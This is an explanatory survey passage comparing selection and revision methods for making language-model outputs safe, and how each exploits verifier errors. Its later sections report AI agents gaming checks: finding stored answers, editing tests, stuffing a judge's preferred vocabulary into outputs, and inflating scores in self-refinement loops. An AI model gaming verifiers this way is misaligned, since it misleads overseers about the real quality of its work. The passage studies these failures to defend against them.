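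In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then critiques its answer, saying that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. In its revision, it advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk. The revision keeps nothing from the first answer, so it is effectively a refusal with a reason. That suits a harmful request, but a good revision of the bin-cleaning recipe would keep the hot water, soap and vinegar.

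Bai and colleagues read samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Later revisions sometimes helped further, but less obviously. Bai and colleagues also scored the answers with models trained on human preferences. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, the helpfulness score fell, and a combined score rose. They warn that such scores become less reliable at high values.

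The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret because every prompt was an attempt to provoke harm. A model that scores only helpfulness probably gives higher scores to responses that comply, so removing the harm would lower the score even if the revision were ideal. The result also doesn't show how much useful content revision would remove from answers to harmless questions.

When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models' revisions were more harmful than with a critique, but large models did about equally well. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. In code, by contrast, better diagnoses led to many more successful repairs. A likely reason is that a model can make a harmful answer harmless by replacing all of it, without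 knowing which part was at fault, whereas fixing one ingredient in a recipe requires more precision.

This is only indirect evidence about a filter for a deployed chatbot, because Bai and colleagues used the revisions as training data. They fine-tuned a new model on revisions for about 183,000 prompts, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. A deployed filter would send a bad revision straight to a user, whereas in their training data it was one example among hundreds of thousands.

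### Revision without a safety instruction

The critique and revision prompts in *Constitutional AI* specify the kind of fault to remove. A general request to improve an answer can instead make it more harmful. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave small language models harmful requests, then asked them to refine their answers over several rounds without mentioning safety. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers rose. Refinement made safe answers harmful almost twice as often as it made harmful answers safe.

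Yang and colleagues also let several copies of the same model read and refine each other's answers. This raised the share of harmful answers too, though by less. In two cases, the group ended with a harmful answer even though every copy had started with a safe one.

They suggest that without a safety instruction, the model treats a refusal as an answer to improve and gradually becomes more willing to help. Earlier work had found that self-refinement, used as a defence, made models safer. The goal of the request also mattered in the code experiments by Shukla and colleagues. Similarly, asking a model to make the household advice "use soap and water" more helpful might produce a stronger but less safe recipe containing bleach.

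There were two exceptions. Refinement lowered the share of harmful answers among copies of a model with 14 billion parameters, mainly because most of the copies answered safely from the start. Groups that mixed models from different developers usually became about as safe as their safest member, and one pair became safer than either of its members.

Mixing models may also help when a fault comes from missing knowledge. If a model has never learned that bleach and vinegar react, it will probably miss the problem when it revises its own recipe, and drawing again from the same model will probably fail for the same reason. A second model might have learned the chemistry.

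### Checking the answer while the model writes it

A system can also interrupt the model before it finishes a harmful answer. Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, do this without any further training of the model:

1. After every 32 tokens, the system pauses the answer and asks the model whether the text so far is harmless or harmful.
2. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to those two words. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the model continues.
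3. Otherwise the system deletes everything after the last checkpoint that passed, and the model writes a new continuation or a safe fallback.

Suppose the bin-cleaning recipe lists soap and vinegar before one checkpoint and bleach before the next. The system would delete the passage with the bleach, keep the earlier text and have the model continue from there. The model samples the new continuation without seeing the deleted text, so this method is closer to rejection sampling on short passages than to rewriting.

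The method greatly reduced the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer:

| Model | Successful attacks without checks | Successful attacks with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to follow instructions | 77.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 89.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to follow instructions | 44.4% | 3.8% |

These models could evidently identify much of the harmful text they generated. Even the base version of Llama, which had no extensive safety training, separated harmful from harmless text reasonably well.

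Phan and colleagues report that the models did as well as before on benign tasks (summarising conversations, school mathematics and exam questions). These tasks seldom look dangerous, so the results give little evidence of how the models handle innocent questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to store bleach safely.

The checks take time, so Phan and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the prompt and the first few tokens, how many checks an answer needs. A harmless question may need only one check, at the end. The method relies on accurate predictions, because a harmful request that looks harmless also gets fewer checks.

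Other methods train the model to correct itself. *REFLECTOR* (2026) first fine-tunes a model on examples of reflection written by a stronger model, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it when to reflect. The paper's reason for this training is that poor reflection can leave the answer unsafe and disrupt the writing.

Such training may improve only the first draft, in which case the correction step adds nothing. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025), which covers models that read both images and text, tested for this by comparing the same model's answers before and after reflection. Under one type of attack, the share of safe answers rose from below 40 percent to over 90 percent, so most of the safe answers came from the correction step. The comparison did not measure whether the revised answers were useful.

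### Projection inside a diffusion language model

Projection needs a measure of distance, which is hard to define for text. In *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025) avoid defining a distance between finished texts by working with probabilities inside a diffusion language model. The model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills it in over many steps. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible token at every position, so taking the most likely token at each position gives a draft of the whole text.

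After a step, the system scores this draft with a toxicity classifier. If the score is above a limit τ, it solves

```
minimise    relative entropy from the model's probabilities to the new ones
subject to  toxicity(most likely text under the new ones) ≤ τ
```

The system can't solve this directly, because picking the most likely token is a discrete choice that gives an optimiser no gradient to follow. Cardei and colleagues replace that choice with a smooth approximation and add a penalty for exceeding the limit. They then adjust the probabilities in small steps and raise the penalty until the draft is within the limit.

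A simplified example with a single position shows what this distance measures. Suppose a classifier for dangerous recipes flags "bleach", and the model gives "bleach" a probability of 0.6 and "soda" 0.4. Making the two words equally likely is a change of only 0.02 nats. If the model gives "bleach" 0.99 and "soda" 0.01, making them equally likely is a change of 0.64 nats. Projection therefore tends to change the words where the model's probabilities were least decisive. Those may not be the least important words, since a model can give similar probabilities to words with opposite meanings, such as "always" and "never".

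To test the method, Cardei and colleagues had the models continue 1,000 openings of toxic texts. The diffusion model was tiny, with 110 million parameters. The table gives the results for a toxicity limit of 0.25, along with those of GPT-2, an old model of similar size that writes one token at a time. Another language model judged coherence on a scale from 0 to 100. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger version of GPT-2, so lower values suggest more natural text.

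| Method | Texts over the limit | Coherence | Mean perplexity | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33.2% | 42.7 | 18.8 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 steered by a toxicity classifier | 16.1% | 18.9 | 46.4 | 34.1 |
| Diffusion model | 32.1% | 20.0 | 46.7 | 39.8 |
| Diffusion model with projection | 0% | 20.2 | 61.6 | 45.4 |

The classifier that measured the violations appears to be the one that the system projected against. The paper scores violations with its "surrogate model" and names no other toxicity classifier, although its chemistry experiment uses a separate program for the final scores. If the classifiers are the same, the result of zero violations shows only that the optimisation worked.

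The coherence result is also weak evidence. Projection left the coherence score almost unchanged, while steering GPT-2 more than halved it. But the model scored only 20 out of 100 to begin with, so the score had little room to fall, and the same method might do more damage to fluent text. Mean perplexity rose by about 15 points and the median by about 6, so a minority of texts probably account for much of the increase.

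Some texts also took much longer to repair than others. In a separate test of 200 texts with the same settings, half took about 12 seconds or less, but the average was over four minutes.

The classifier was trained on internet comments labelled as toxic, insulting and so on, so it would probably not flag a polite recipe for chlorine gas. The projection method could use a classifier for dangerous advice instead, but it would then let through any dangerous advice that classifier missed.

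### Selecting whole answers

Simple selection does better on safety than one might expect. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-n with two more elaborate methods, both of which have helped models solve reasoning problems. Beam search keeps several unfinished answers and repeatedly extends the best ones. Tree search also explores possible continuations before it chooses.

The researchers attacked Llama 3 8B by supplying the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. With equal computation for every method, the attacks succeeded this often on two sets of harmful requests:

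| Method | HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-n | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

Best-of-n did better than the two search methods because it runs the reward model only once per answer. A search method runs it for every continuation it considers, which uses computation that could have generated more answers. A system can also take a vote among many attempts at a mathematics problem because there is a single correct answer, whereas safe answers to an open question can all be different.

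SAFFRON-1 keeps the search but reduces the computation it requires. Qiu and colleagues trained a reward model that scores every possible next token in one run, using 4 million scores from the original reward model as examples. The new model's scores are arbitrary for tokens that never appeared in its training data, so the search excludes those tokens. SAFFRON-1 needed roughly a third as much computation as the best other method to reduce the attacks' success rate to about 40 percent.

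Four in ten attacks on HEx-PHI still succeeded, and the answers were at most 32 tokens long. Many household recipes would not reach the dangerous ingredient in that length, so the figures are weak evidence about harm that appears late in an answer.

### Filtering tokens by how the answer may end

A check on the text so far can't object to bleach before the model writes it. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, look ahead instead. They define the value of an unfinished answer as the probability that it will end up safe if the generator continues without interference. The same kind of probability corrects the distortion from token masking. Here the system compares it with a threshold c:

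1. Draw several candidates for the next token from the generator.
2. Estimate the value of the answer with each candidate added.
3. Keep the first candidate whose value is at least c.
4. If no candidate reaches c, keep the one with the highest value and continue.

After "half a cup of vinegar and", the token "bleach" would have a low value and "hot" a high one. The filter may act earlier if the model usually suggests adding bleach after a certain phrase.

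Einbinder and colleagues prove a **safety floor**, which means that after every token, the filtered answer has a probability of at least c of ending up safe. Once a token passes the filter, this probability is at least c even if no later tokens are filtered, and filtering them can only raise it.

The proof assumes that the system has the exact value and that at least one possible token always passes. The filter would then never let an unsafe answer finish. A complete answer has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, so the final token of an unsafe answer could not pass.

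A real system has only an estimate of the value. Einbinder and colleagues estimate it with a small network that takes the generator's internal state as input and is trained on answers labelled by a language-model judge. The floor doesn't hold for this estimate, and in any case step 4 lets the answer continue below the threshold.

They also prove a limit on needless interventions, which change an answer that would have been safe. If p is the probability that the generator answers a given prompt safely, the share of safe answers that the filter changes is at most

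```
c / (1 − c) × average of (1 − p) / p
```

If p = 0.9 for every prompt, this is 11 percent when c = 0.5 and 44 percent when c = 0.8. This guarantee also requires the exact value. If the system has only an estimate, it can restore the guarantee by adjusting c on a separate set of safe answers, but no such adjustment restores the safety floor.

The following table gives results on three sets of prompts. The last column is the share of safe answers that the filter was allowed to change.

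| Prompts | Harmless without the filter | Harmless with the filter | Permitted needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 65% |

These gains came at settings that let the filter intervene in around half or more of the safe answers. In other tests, the rate of needless interventions was close to the permitted rate. Replacing one token can be a small change, and filtered answers stayed closer to the originals than answers from competing methods did, with similar helpfulness. But the same small language model labelled the training data and judged the results, so an independent judge might find a smaller gain.

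### Combining selection with revision

The nearest thing to a direct contest between selection and revision comes from *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025), which combines the two:

1. The model writes five answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. The model compares the best answer with the worst and explains what makes one better.
3. It turns this explanation into instructions and writes five new answers that follow them.
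4. After two rounds of steps 2 and 3, the system releases the highest-scoring answer of all 15.

A GPT-4 judge preferred the combined method's answers to those from best-of-30 in 65.2 percent of comparisons and to those from best-of-60 in 57.5 percent. The combined method also generated fewer texts than either, since it needed only 15 answers and a few explanations and instructions.

The judge assessed general quality, so this isn't evidence that revision makes answers safer than selection does. It also isn't quite evidence for revision alone, because models that already had preference training improved only slightly when they refined their best answer without seeing a bad one for contrast. A model with 8 billion parameters got worse with each round of the full method, apparently because it couldn't follow the instructions well enough.

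Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Self-Attention Network*, instead have the model analyse the four highest-scoring candidates, write a new answer that combines their strengths, and then revise it. This improved the small model that the other method had made worse, perhaps because comparing concrete answers is easier than following abstract advice.

Both papers report results on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for exaggerated caution. A model scores well if it answers the safe prompts and refuses the unsafe ones. Accuracy with gpt-oss 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was 84.5 percent for a single answer, 86.0 percent with *Test-Time Preference Optimization* and 86.3 percent with merging. These small gains suggest that revision didn't make the model more evasive.

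Merging produced a much larger gain with Llama 3.1 70B, from 69.2 to 81.7 percent. But Mo and colleagues used a compressed version of that model, and its starting score was far below the 88.7 percent in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*. Part of the gain may have come from the low starting point.

Both methods also raised the score on BeaverTails, a safety benchmark. This is weaker evidence, because the score came from a reward model, apparently the same one used to select the answers.

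Merging can combine safe candidates into an unsafe answer, a risk that plain selection and the revision of a single answer don't share. One candidate might recommend vinegar and another bleach. Each is safe on its own, but following a merged answer that recommends both could produce chlorine gas. The verifier therefore has to check the merged answer even if every candidate passed.

### What the user receives

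The bin-cleaning question shows how answers that avoid or pass a safety check can still differ in quality. These outcomes are hypothetical:

| How the system handled the recipe | Released answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete revision | Keeps the mixture but advises opening a window | Harmful content remains |
| Overcautious revision | Soap and water, with several paragraphs of warnings | Needless caveats hide the advice |
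| Evasive revision | Suggests calling a professional cleaner | The useful content is gone |
| Selection of another recipe | Soap and water, with matching instructions | It may clean less well |
| Selection by safety score alone | A refusal | The user gets no help |

In *Constitutional AI*, the first revision removed most of the harm but not all of it. The revised answers were rarely evasive and usually engaged with the sensitive topic.

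The needless caveats in that project came from too much reinforcement learning, not from revision. The final model ended many answers to hostile prompts with reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Training can also make refusals repetitive. In the case studies by Qiu and colleagues, a model trained to resist the same attack opened 77 percent of its answers with an identical refusal. SAFFRON-1's answers were more varied and sometimes more useful, for example when they directed a person in distress to a crisis line.

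Selection loses some of its advantage in coherence when the system chooses among pieces of an answer instead of whole answers. In the attack that Qiu and colleagues used, the attacker fixes the opening words, so a safe answer begins as if the model will comply and then turns into a refusal. A filter that intervenes late in an answer can cause a similar break. If a recipe has already mentioned "three powerful ingredients", blocking the third leaves the list incomplete. A full rewrite could also correct the opening.

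No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured both the safety and the usefulness of selection and revision with equal compute. For the bin-cleaning question, selection is probably the better first choice. The bleach was optional, so a second sample would often leave it out, and the new recipe would need no editing. If new recipes keep including bleach, revision by a model that can detect the danger makes more sense.

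Selection can be as evasive as a bad revision if the system ranks answers by safety alone, because a refusal usually gets the best safety score. If the system instead removes unsafe answers first and then ranks the rest by usefulness, it chooses a refusal only when no more useful answer passes the safety check.

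## How each method exploits the verifier's errors

A verifier can be gamed without any intent to cheat, because each candidate's score is its real quality plus an error. A candidate can come first because it is good or because the verifier overrated it, and usually both contribute. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the **winner's curse** in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

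The top-scoring candidate can be overrated and still be better than one picked at random. If quality and the verifier's error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the top candidate's apparent advantage is real, and its quality keeps rising as n grows. Its quality falls with n only if the candidates at the very top of the ranking are worse than those just below them.

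### When more candidates make the answer worse

Suppose a chatbot writes three kinds of bin-cleaning recipe, and a verifier scores them from 0 to 10. The verifier doesn't recognise bleach when a recipe calls it sodium hypochlorite, and it gives such recipes full marks for cleaning power.

| Recipe | Share of draws | Verifier's score | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but safe | 70% | 4 | 4 |
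| Good and safe | 29% | 8 | 8 |
| Vinegar with disguised bleach | 1% | 10 | 0 |

Best-of-n releases disguised bleach whenever the batch contains any, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n. It releases a weak recipe only if all n are weak, which happens with probability 0.7^n.

| Candidates | Chance of disguised bleach | Average score | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.2 | 5.1 |
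| 4 | 4% | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 8% | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 15% | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| 64 | 47% | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| 256 | 92% | 9.8 | 0.6 |

The first few extra candidates help because they replace weak recipes with good ones. Beyond eight, almost every batch already contains a good recipe, so further draws mostly raise the chance of finding one with disguised bleach. A developer who watches only the average score sees steady improvement. Testing the verifier on ordinary drafts wouldn't reveal much, since it judges 99 percent of them correctly.

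If the verifier overrates a common output, average quality starts to fall with only two candidates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, in which the output the verifier scores highest is worthless and makes up half of all draws. Choosing the higher-scoring of two candidates then lowers average quality from 0.31 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

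Average quality can change direction more than once as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it does so at most once, whatever the pattern of errors. If one recipe in 100,000 were excellent and outscored even the disguised bleach, quality would rise, fall, and rise again once n reached the hundreds of thousands. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if real quality has a single peak as the score increases, as it does in the table.

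### Tuning n or softening the choice

The simplest remedy is to stop at the right n, which is eight in this example. **Soft best-of-n** instead keeps the whole batch but chooses less sharply. It releases candidate i with a probability proportional to

```
exp(λ × score_i)
```

When λ is zero, every candidate in the batch is equally likely. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best n or λ. For soft best-of-n, it finds the λ at which score and real quality are uncorrelated among the outputs the system would release. A sharper choice helps if higher-scoring outputs are still better, but the choice is already too sharp if they are worse. The algorithm needs a sample of outputs with trusted quality ratings only once.

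The first test of tuned softening used 60,000 generated responses to one summarisation prompt and a verifier built to be right except at the top of its range, where higher scores meant lower quality. When this fault covered the top 5 percent of scores, tuned softening gave about 10 percent more real quality than best-of-n with about 50 or more candidates. In a second experiment, small reward models learned from the noisy preferences of a larger one, which served as the standard of real quality. Tuning again found the peak in real quality where there was one. Where a reward model was wrong throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, at which the scores have no effect.

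### Coverage and a regularised alternative

Huang and colleagues bound how far best-of-n can fall short of an ideal rule. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

```
C / n  +  √(n × ε²)
```

C is the **coverage** coefficient, which is larger when the generator rarely produces the outputs that the ideal rule would release. If the ideal rule is rejection sampling with an exact check, C is 1/β. ε² is the verifier's mean squared error on ordinary draws.

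The first term falls as n grows because the batch is more likely to contain a good output. The second term rises because best-of-n can make any output up to n times as likely, which can multiply the verifier's mean squared error on the outputs it releases by up to n. With the recipe scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ε² is only 0.01. At n = 64, the second term allows an average error of 0.8, and the actual average error is 0.47.

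Best-of-n uses n for two conflicting purposes, finding good outputs and limiting the damage from errors. The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, separates them. It aims to release each output y with probability

```
π(y) × max(0, (score − b) / a)
```

The developer sets the degree of caution by choosing a, and the system estimates the b that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It then draws candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to the second factor. That factor grows linearly with the score, so a highly overrated output gains much less than under an exponential rule. For any fixed a, the guarantee doesn't get worse as n increases.

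Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using up to 8,192 candidates from the small model Phi-3-Mini. On school mathematics problems with the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to a single draw, while the regularised method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the regularised method by 12.4 percent. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error, even though the regularised method used its best setting of a. The regularised method seems to be useful mainly as protection against a poor verifier.

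All these rules can run on the recipe example:

| Rule | Chance of disguised bleach | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 47% | 4.2 |
| Best-of-8, the best n | 8% | 7.2 |
| Soft choice from a very large batch, best λ | 10% | 6.7 |
| Regularised method, best a | 5% | 7.6 |
| First recipe that scores at least 8 | 3% | 7.7 |

Plain rejection sampling does best here. It stops at the first recipe that passes and never searches for a higher score, so the chance of disguised bleach stays at 1 in 30 however many draws the system can make. This advantage depends on all the good recipes being equally good. If their quality varied widely, using a pass mark would lose the benefit of ranking them.

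### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of outputs that look unlike those the reward model can judge reliably. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. On an unusual answer, this network makes larger mistakes, and the system subtracts them from the score:

```
adjusted score = score − λ × (prediction error)²
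```

They trained the network only on school mathematics and tested it on three sets of problems, with up to 512 answers per problem from Llama 3.2 3B. Each cell shows the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512.

| Basis for choosing | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Varied reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
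| Score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on school mathematics. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty, so the reward model's scores were misleading there.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th, apparently because the answer didn't end in the required format.

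Familiarity is also a poor measure of safety. The penalty would catch recipes with disguised bleach only if they read unlike typical recipes. It could miss a recipe that mixes bleach and vinegar in ordinary household language, and it would lower the score of an unusual but safe method. Yu, Wu and Block expect their results to carry over to safety but didn't test this.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

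Selection also exploits errors in physical predictions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to choose among a robot policy's proposed motions. The simulator had one of three deliberate faults: random errors of about 10 centimetres in predicted object positions, an arm that responded too weakly, or one that responded too strongly. The robot itself moved in an accurate simulation.

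Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 still helped slightly. The share of episodes that finished safely rose from 43.8 to 47.0 percent with the faulty simulators and to 49.8 percent with an accurate one. Violations of safety rules fell from 10.3 to 9.1 percent with the faulty simulators and to 4.5 percent with the accurate one.

In some groups of tasks, safe completion rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. On the hardest tasks near human hands, with the over-responsive arm, it dropped from 82 percent with 30 candidates to 70 percent with 75, while violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. Khattar and colleagues picked out these tasks because they showed the effect, so the tasks aren't typical. CAST, which certifies motions before ranking them, also succeeded less often with large batches.

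Checking safety before ranking doesn't solve the problem if the safety check is wrong. Khattar and colleagues applied this order to saved decisions from the runs with position errors. This method chose an unsafe motion that the simulator had predicted to be safe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates, and in 161 with 75. Part of the increase may come from decisions where none of the first five candidates passed the check, which entered the count only when a larger batch included one that passed.

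At the best settings, softening the choice among 75 candidates raised safe completion by about 4 points for each arm fault and about 1 point for position errors. Changing the relative weights of safety and task progress restored performance on the tasks near human hands, but it made little difference overall for the over-responsive arm and worsened results for the under-responsive one.

Selection doesn't always increase gaming. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a model chose among an agent's possible next actions. A judge with access to the tests and reference solutions found cheating in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, and cheating was no more common with selection. The judge looked for actions such as editing the tests, so it might have missed wrong solutions that involved no cheating.

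### Essays that improved only for the judge

In repair, the verifier's errors can enter through its feedback. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, demonstrated this with two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They started with 23 college application essays by real students:

1. A language model acting as judge scored the essay against a rubric and wrote feedback.
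2. The same model, acting as author, revised the essay.
3. The two steps repeated until there were five revisions.

Human annotators with humanities backgrounds scored the essays against the same rubric. Three people rated each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings and stayed high, while the human ratings fell in the last round. Grammar kept improving in both the human and judge ratings, but the human ratings for depth, detail and style levelled off or declined.

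A fresh copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the shared conversation, not simply from using a language model as a judge. The judge's scores differed clearly from the human ratings when judge and author could see the same number of earlier rounds. When one could see more rounds than the other, the difference was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that identical context leads the judge and author to misread the rubric in the same way.

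GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but human ratings of its later essays went up. This suggests that stronger models are less prone to the problem, though two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

### Do current models still do this?

No newer study seems to repeat this design with a current model and human ratings of every round. The closest is *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), in which models revised their projects in response to a grader's feedback. The average score of GPT-6 Luna's projects rose from 75 to 88 percent. All seven grader models together gave the final versions an average of 86 percent, so little of the gain was specific to the grader that guided the revisions. For GPT-6 Sol, the average rose from 89 to 93 percent, and the seven graders' average was 92 percent. These results are more encouraging than the essay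 study's, but all the graders were language models and may overlook the same flaws.

*Vibe Patenting* (2026) compared revising patent drafts using a judge's feedback with revising them after only a general request to do so. After four rounds, the judge's average score for drafts by one version of the writing model had risen from 5.43 to 6.71 with feedback and to 6.33 without. The same judge gave the feedback and scored the drafts, so the extra gain may not be real. In a separate comparison, its scores for the drafts' figures were on average 2.61 points higher than a patent attorney's.

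More rounds can make gaming more common. An earlier study reproduced in *SpecBench* (2026) had agents repeatedly optimise programs against a proxy measure of performance. After 10 steps, this measure had improved without any improvement in realistic performance in 26.4 percent of cases. That share rose to 57.8 percent after 100 steps.

### When the loop repairs its own instructions

Some systems repair the instructions that produce later outputs, so a single exploit can affect all of those outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such systems for contract review and code assessment. In each loop, one model rewrites another model's instructions, and the system keeps the changes that improve the measured result.

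In one case, a language-model judge checked whether the system's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The rewritten instructions told the system to fill every explanation with the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system was no better at finding defects.

Another loop revised a code-quality judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to reference scores on a five-point scale. One revision deleted the scoring guide, after which the judge's replies contained no readable scores, and the surrounding software silently recorded a 3 each time. The judge's earlier ratings had been generous, and 3 was closer to the typical reference score than they were. The average error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the broken instructions.

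The same project shows how tuning can make a verifier look more accurate than it is. After tuning on 15 software directories, the judge matched the reference scores on 80 percent of them, but on only 51.9 percent of the full set of 54. If the full set included those 15, agreement on the other 39 was only about 41 percent. Part of the drop may be due to a change in who set the reference scores, since people scored the first 15 directories and a model scored the rest.

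A language model also reviewed each proposed change before the system applied it. In about 50 rounds, the model approved six changes that lowered the measured results, including one drop from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The system reversed them after rerunning the tests. Wahi warns that when the reviewer explains why it rejected a change, the next attempt may be better or may only be more likely to pass review.

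These are observations from one developer's systems, mostly with small test sets and single runs. They show how loops can fail, but not how often.

### Does repair game verifiers more than selection?

There is a plausible argument that it does:

1. Selection can make any bad output at most n times as likely as it was under the generator.
2. Rewriting has no such limit.
3. The rewriter sees the verifier's feedback, while the generator in plain selection does not.
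4. Repair therefore exploits the verifier's errors more.

The n-fold limit protects against bad outputs when they are rare and n is small. It gives little protection in the recipe example with 64 candidates, where recipes containing disguised bleach go from 1 percent of draws to 47 percent of releases. The limit also applies to only one decision at a time. Suppose a robot makes 40 decisions per episode, choosing from 75 candidate motions each time, and one motion in 10,000 is unsafe but gets the top score. The robot would then execute such a motion in about a quarter of episodes.

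Rewriting has no built-in limit on how far it can move from a model's first drafts. If the feedback is only that the word "bleach" is forbidden, a model might switch to "sodium hypochlorite" in half of its revisions, even though it used that name in only 1 percent of its first drafts. But the same freedom lets it remove the bleach every time. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares two sets of possible changes to a generator. The set that allowed much larger changes had less room for exploitation, because those changes led away from the verifier's error. Exploitation therefore depends on whether a method moves towards the errors, and a rewriter that understands the hazard may move away from them.

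Feedback is the strongest part of the argument. Choosing one of eight candidates conveys at most three bits of information about the verifier's preferences, while a written critique can convey far more. The effect depends on whether the critique describes the danger ("Bleach and vinegar release chlorine gas") or the verifier ("the word bleach failed the check"). Selection can also leak information, for example when a system puts high-scoring answers into the context for later draws.

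The number of revision rounds or candidates matters as much as the choice of method. A single revision gives the model one chance to adapt to the verifier, while best-of-1,000 gives 1,000 chances to produce an output that exploits the verifier's errors. In the recipe example, best-of-8 releases a recipe with disguised bleach 7.7 percent of the time. One round of repair would be safer if it left or created this fault in fewer than 7.7 percent of outputs.

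If a certificate is sound and its assumptions hold, neither selection nor repair can produce a false pass. Both can still exploit what the certificate doesn't cover. Selection among certified motions can favour those whose usefulness a critic overrates. Repair by projection can push a robot to the edge of the approved area, where an obstacle missing from the certificate's model would do the most harm. In code, an analyser that checks only for vulnerabilities accepts a repair that deletes the vulnerable code.

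Which method is more exposed to the verifier's errors depends on how each is used. Long repair loops in which a language model sees its judge's comments are probably more exposed than best-of-n with a handful of candidates, but a single repair based on facts may be less exposed than selection from hundreds of candidates. No published study seems to have compared the two methods using the same faulty verifier and equal compute.

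### Holding back a second verifier

The system uses a **held-out verifier** only once, to check the final output after selection or repair. If the output fails, the system uses the fallback. The rewriter gets no feedback from this verifier, so it can't adapt to it directly.

Such a verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on its own judgements of its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers its judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers than before. Even when three different models had to agree, they accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, up from 44 percent. Training optimizes against a judge more strongly than one round of selection or repair does, but Zhou found the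 same pattern when best-of-n selected answers without training.

Changing the procedure worked much better than changing the model. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the candidate, it accepted 1.2 percent of the wrong answers, down from 71.9 percent. If the judge's answer is truly independent and the judge accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake itself, so its rate of false passes on those problems can't exceed its own error rate.

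This is harder to do for safety, where many different answers are acceptable. A judge could still list the dangerous combinations of cleaning products before reading a recipe, then check the ingredients against it.

For code, developers can hide some tests from the agent. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting cheating by coding agents, flags programs that pass every visible test but fail a hidden one. A person then reviews the flagged programs, because an agent that didn't cheat can also make a mistake that only the hidden tests reveal.

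In early runs described in Wahi's field report, agents scored 100 percent on a contract-review suite because they had found the stored answers. They also matched a reference answer that was obviously wrong, which they could not have done without cheating. When they had no access to the answer files, they scored 68.1 percent.

Separating the signals can also work in long-running loops. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents rewrote their own software, with different signals used for their ordinary work and for choosing which version to keep. On 38 held-out programming cases, the original agent gamed the measure in 55 percent, a later version in 39 percent and the latest in 32 percent. The study doesn't establish which changes caused the decline.

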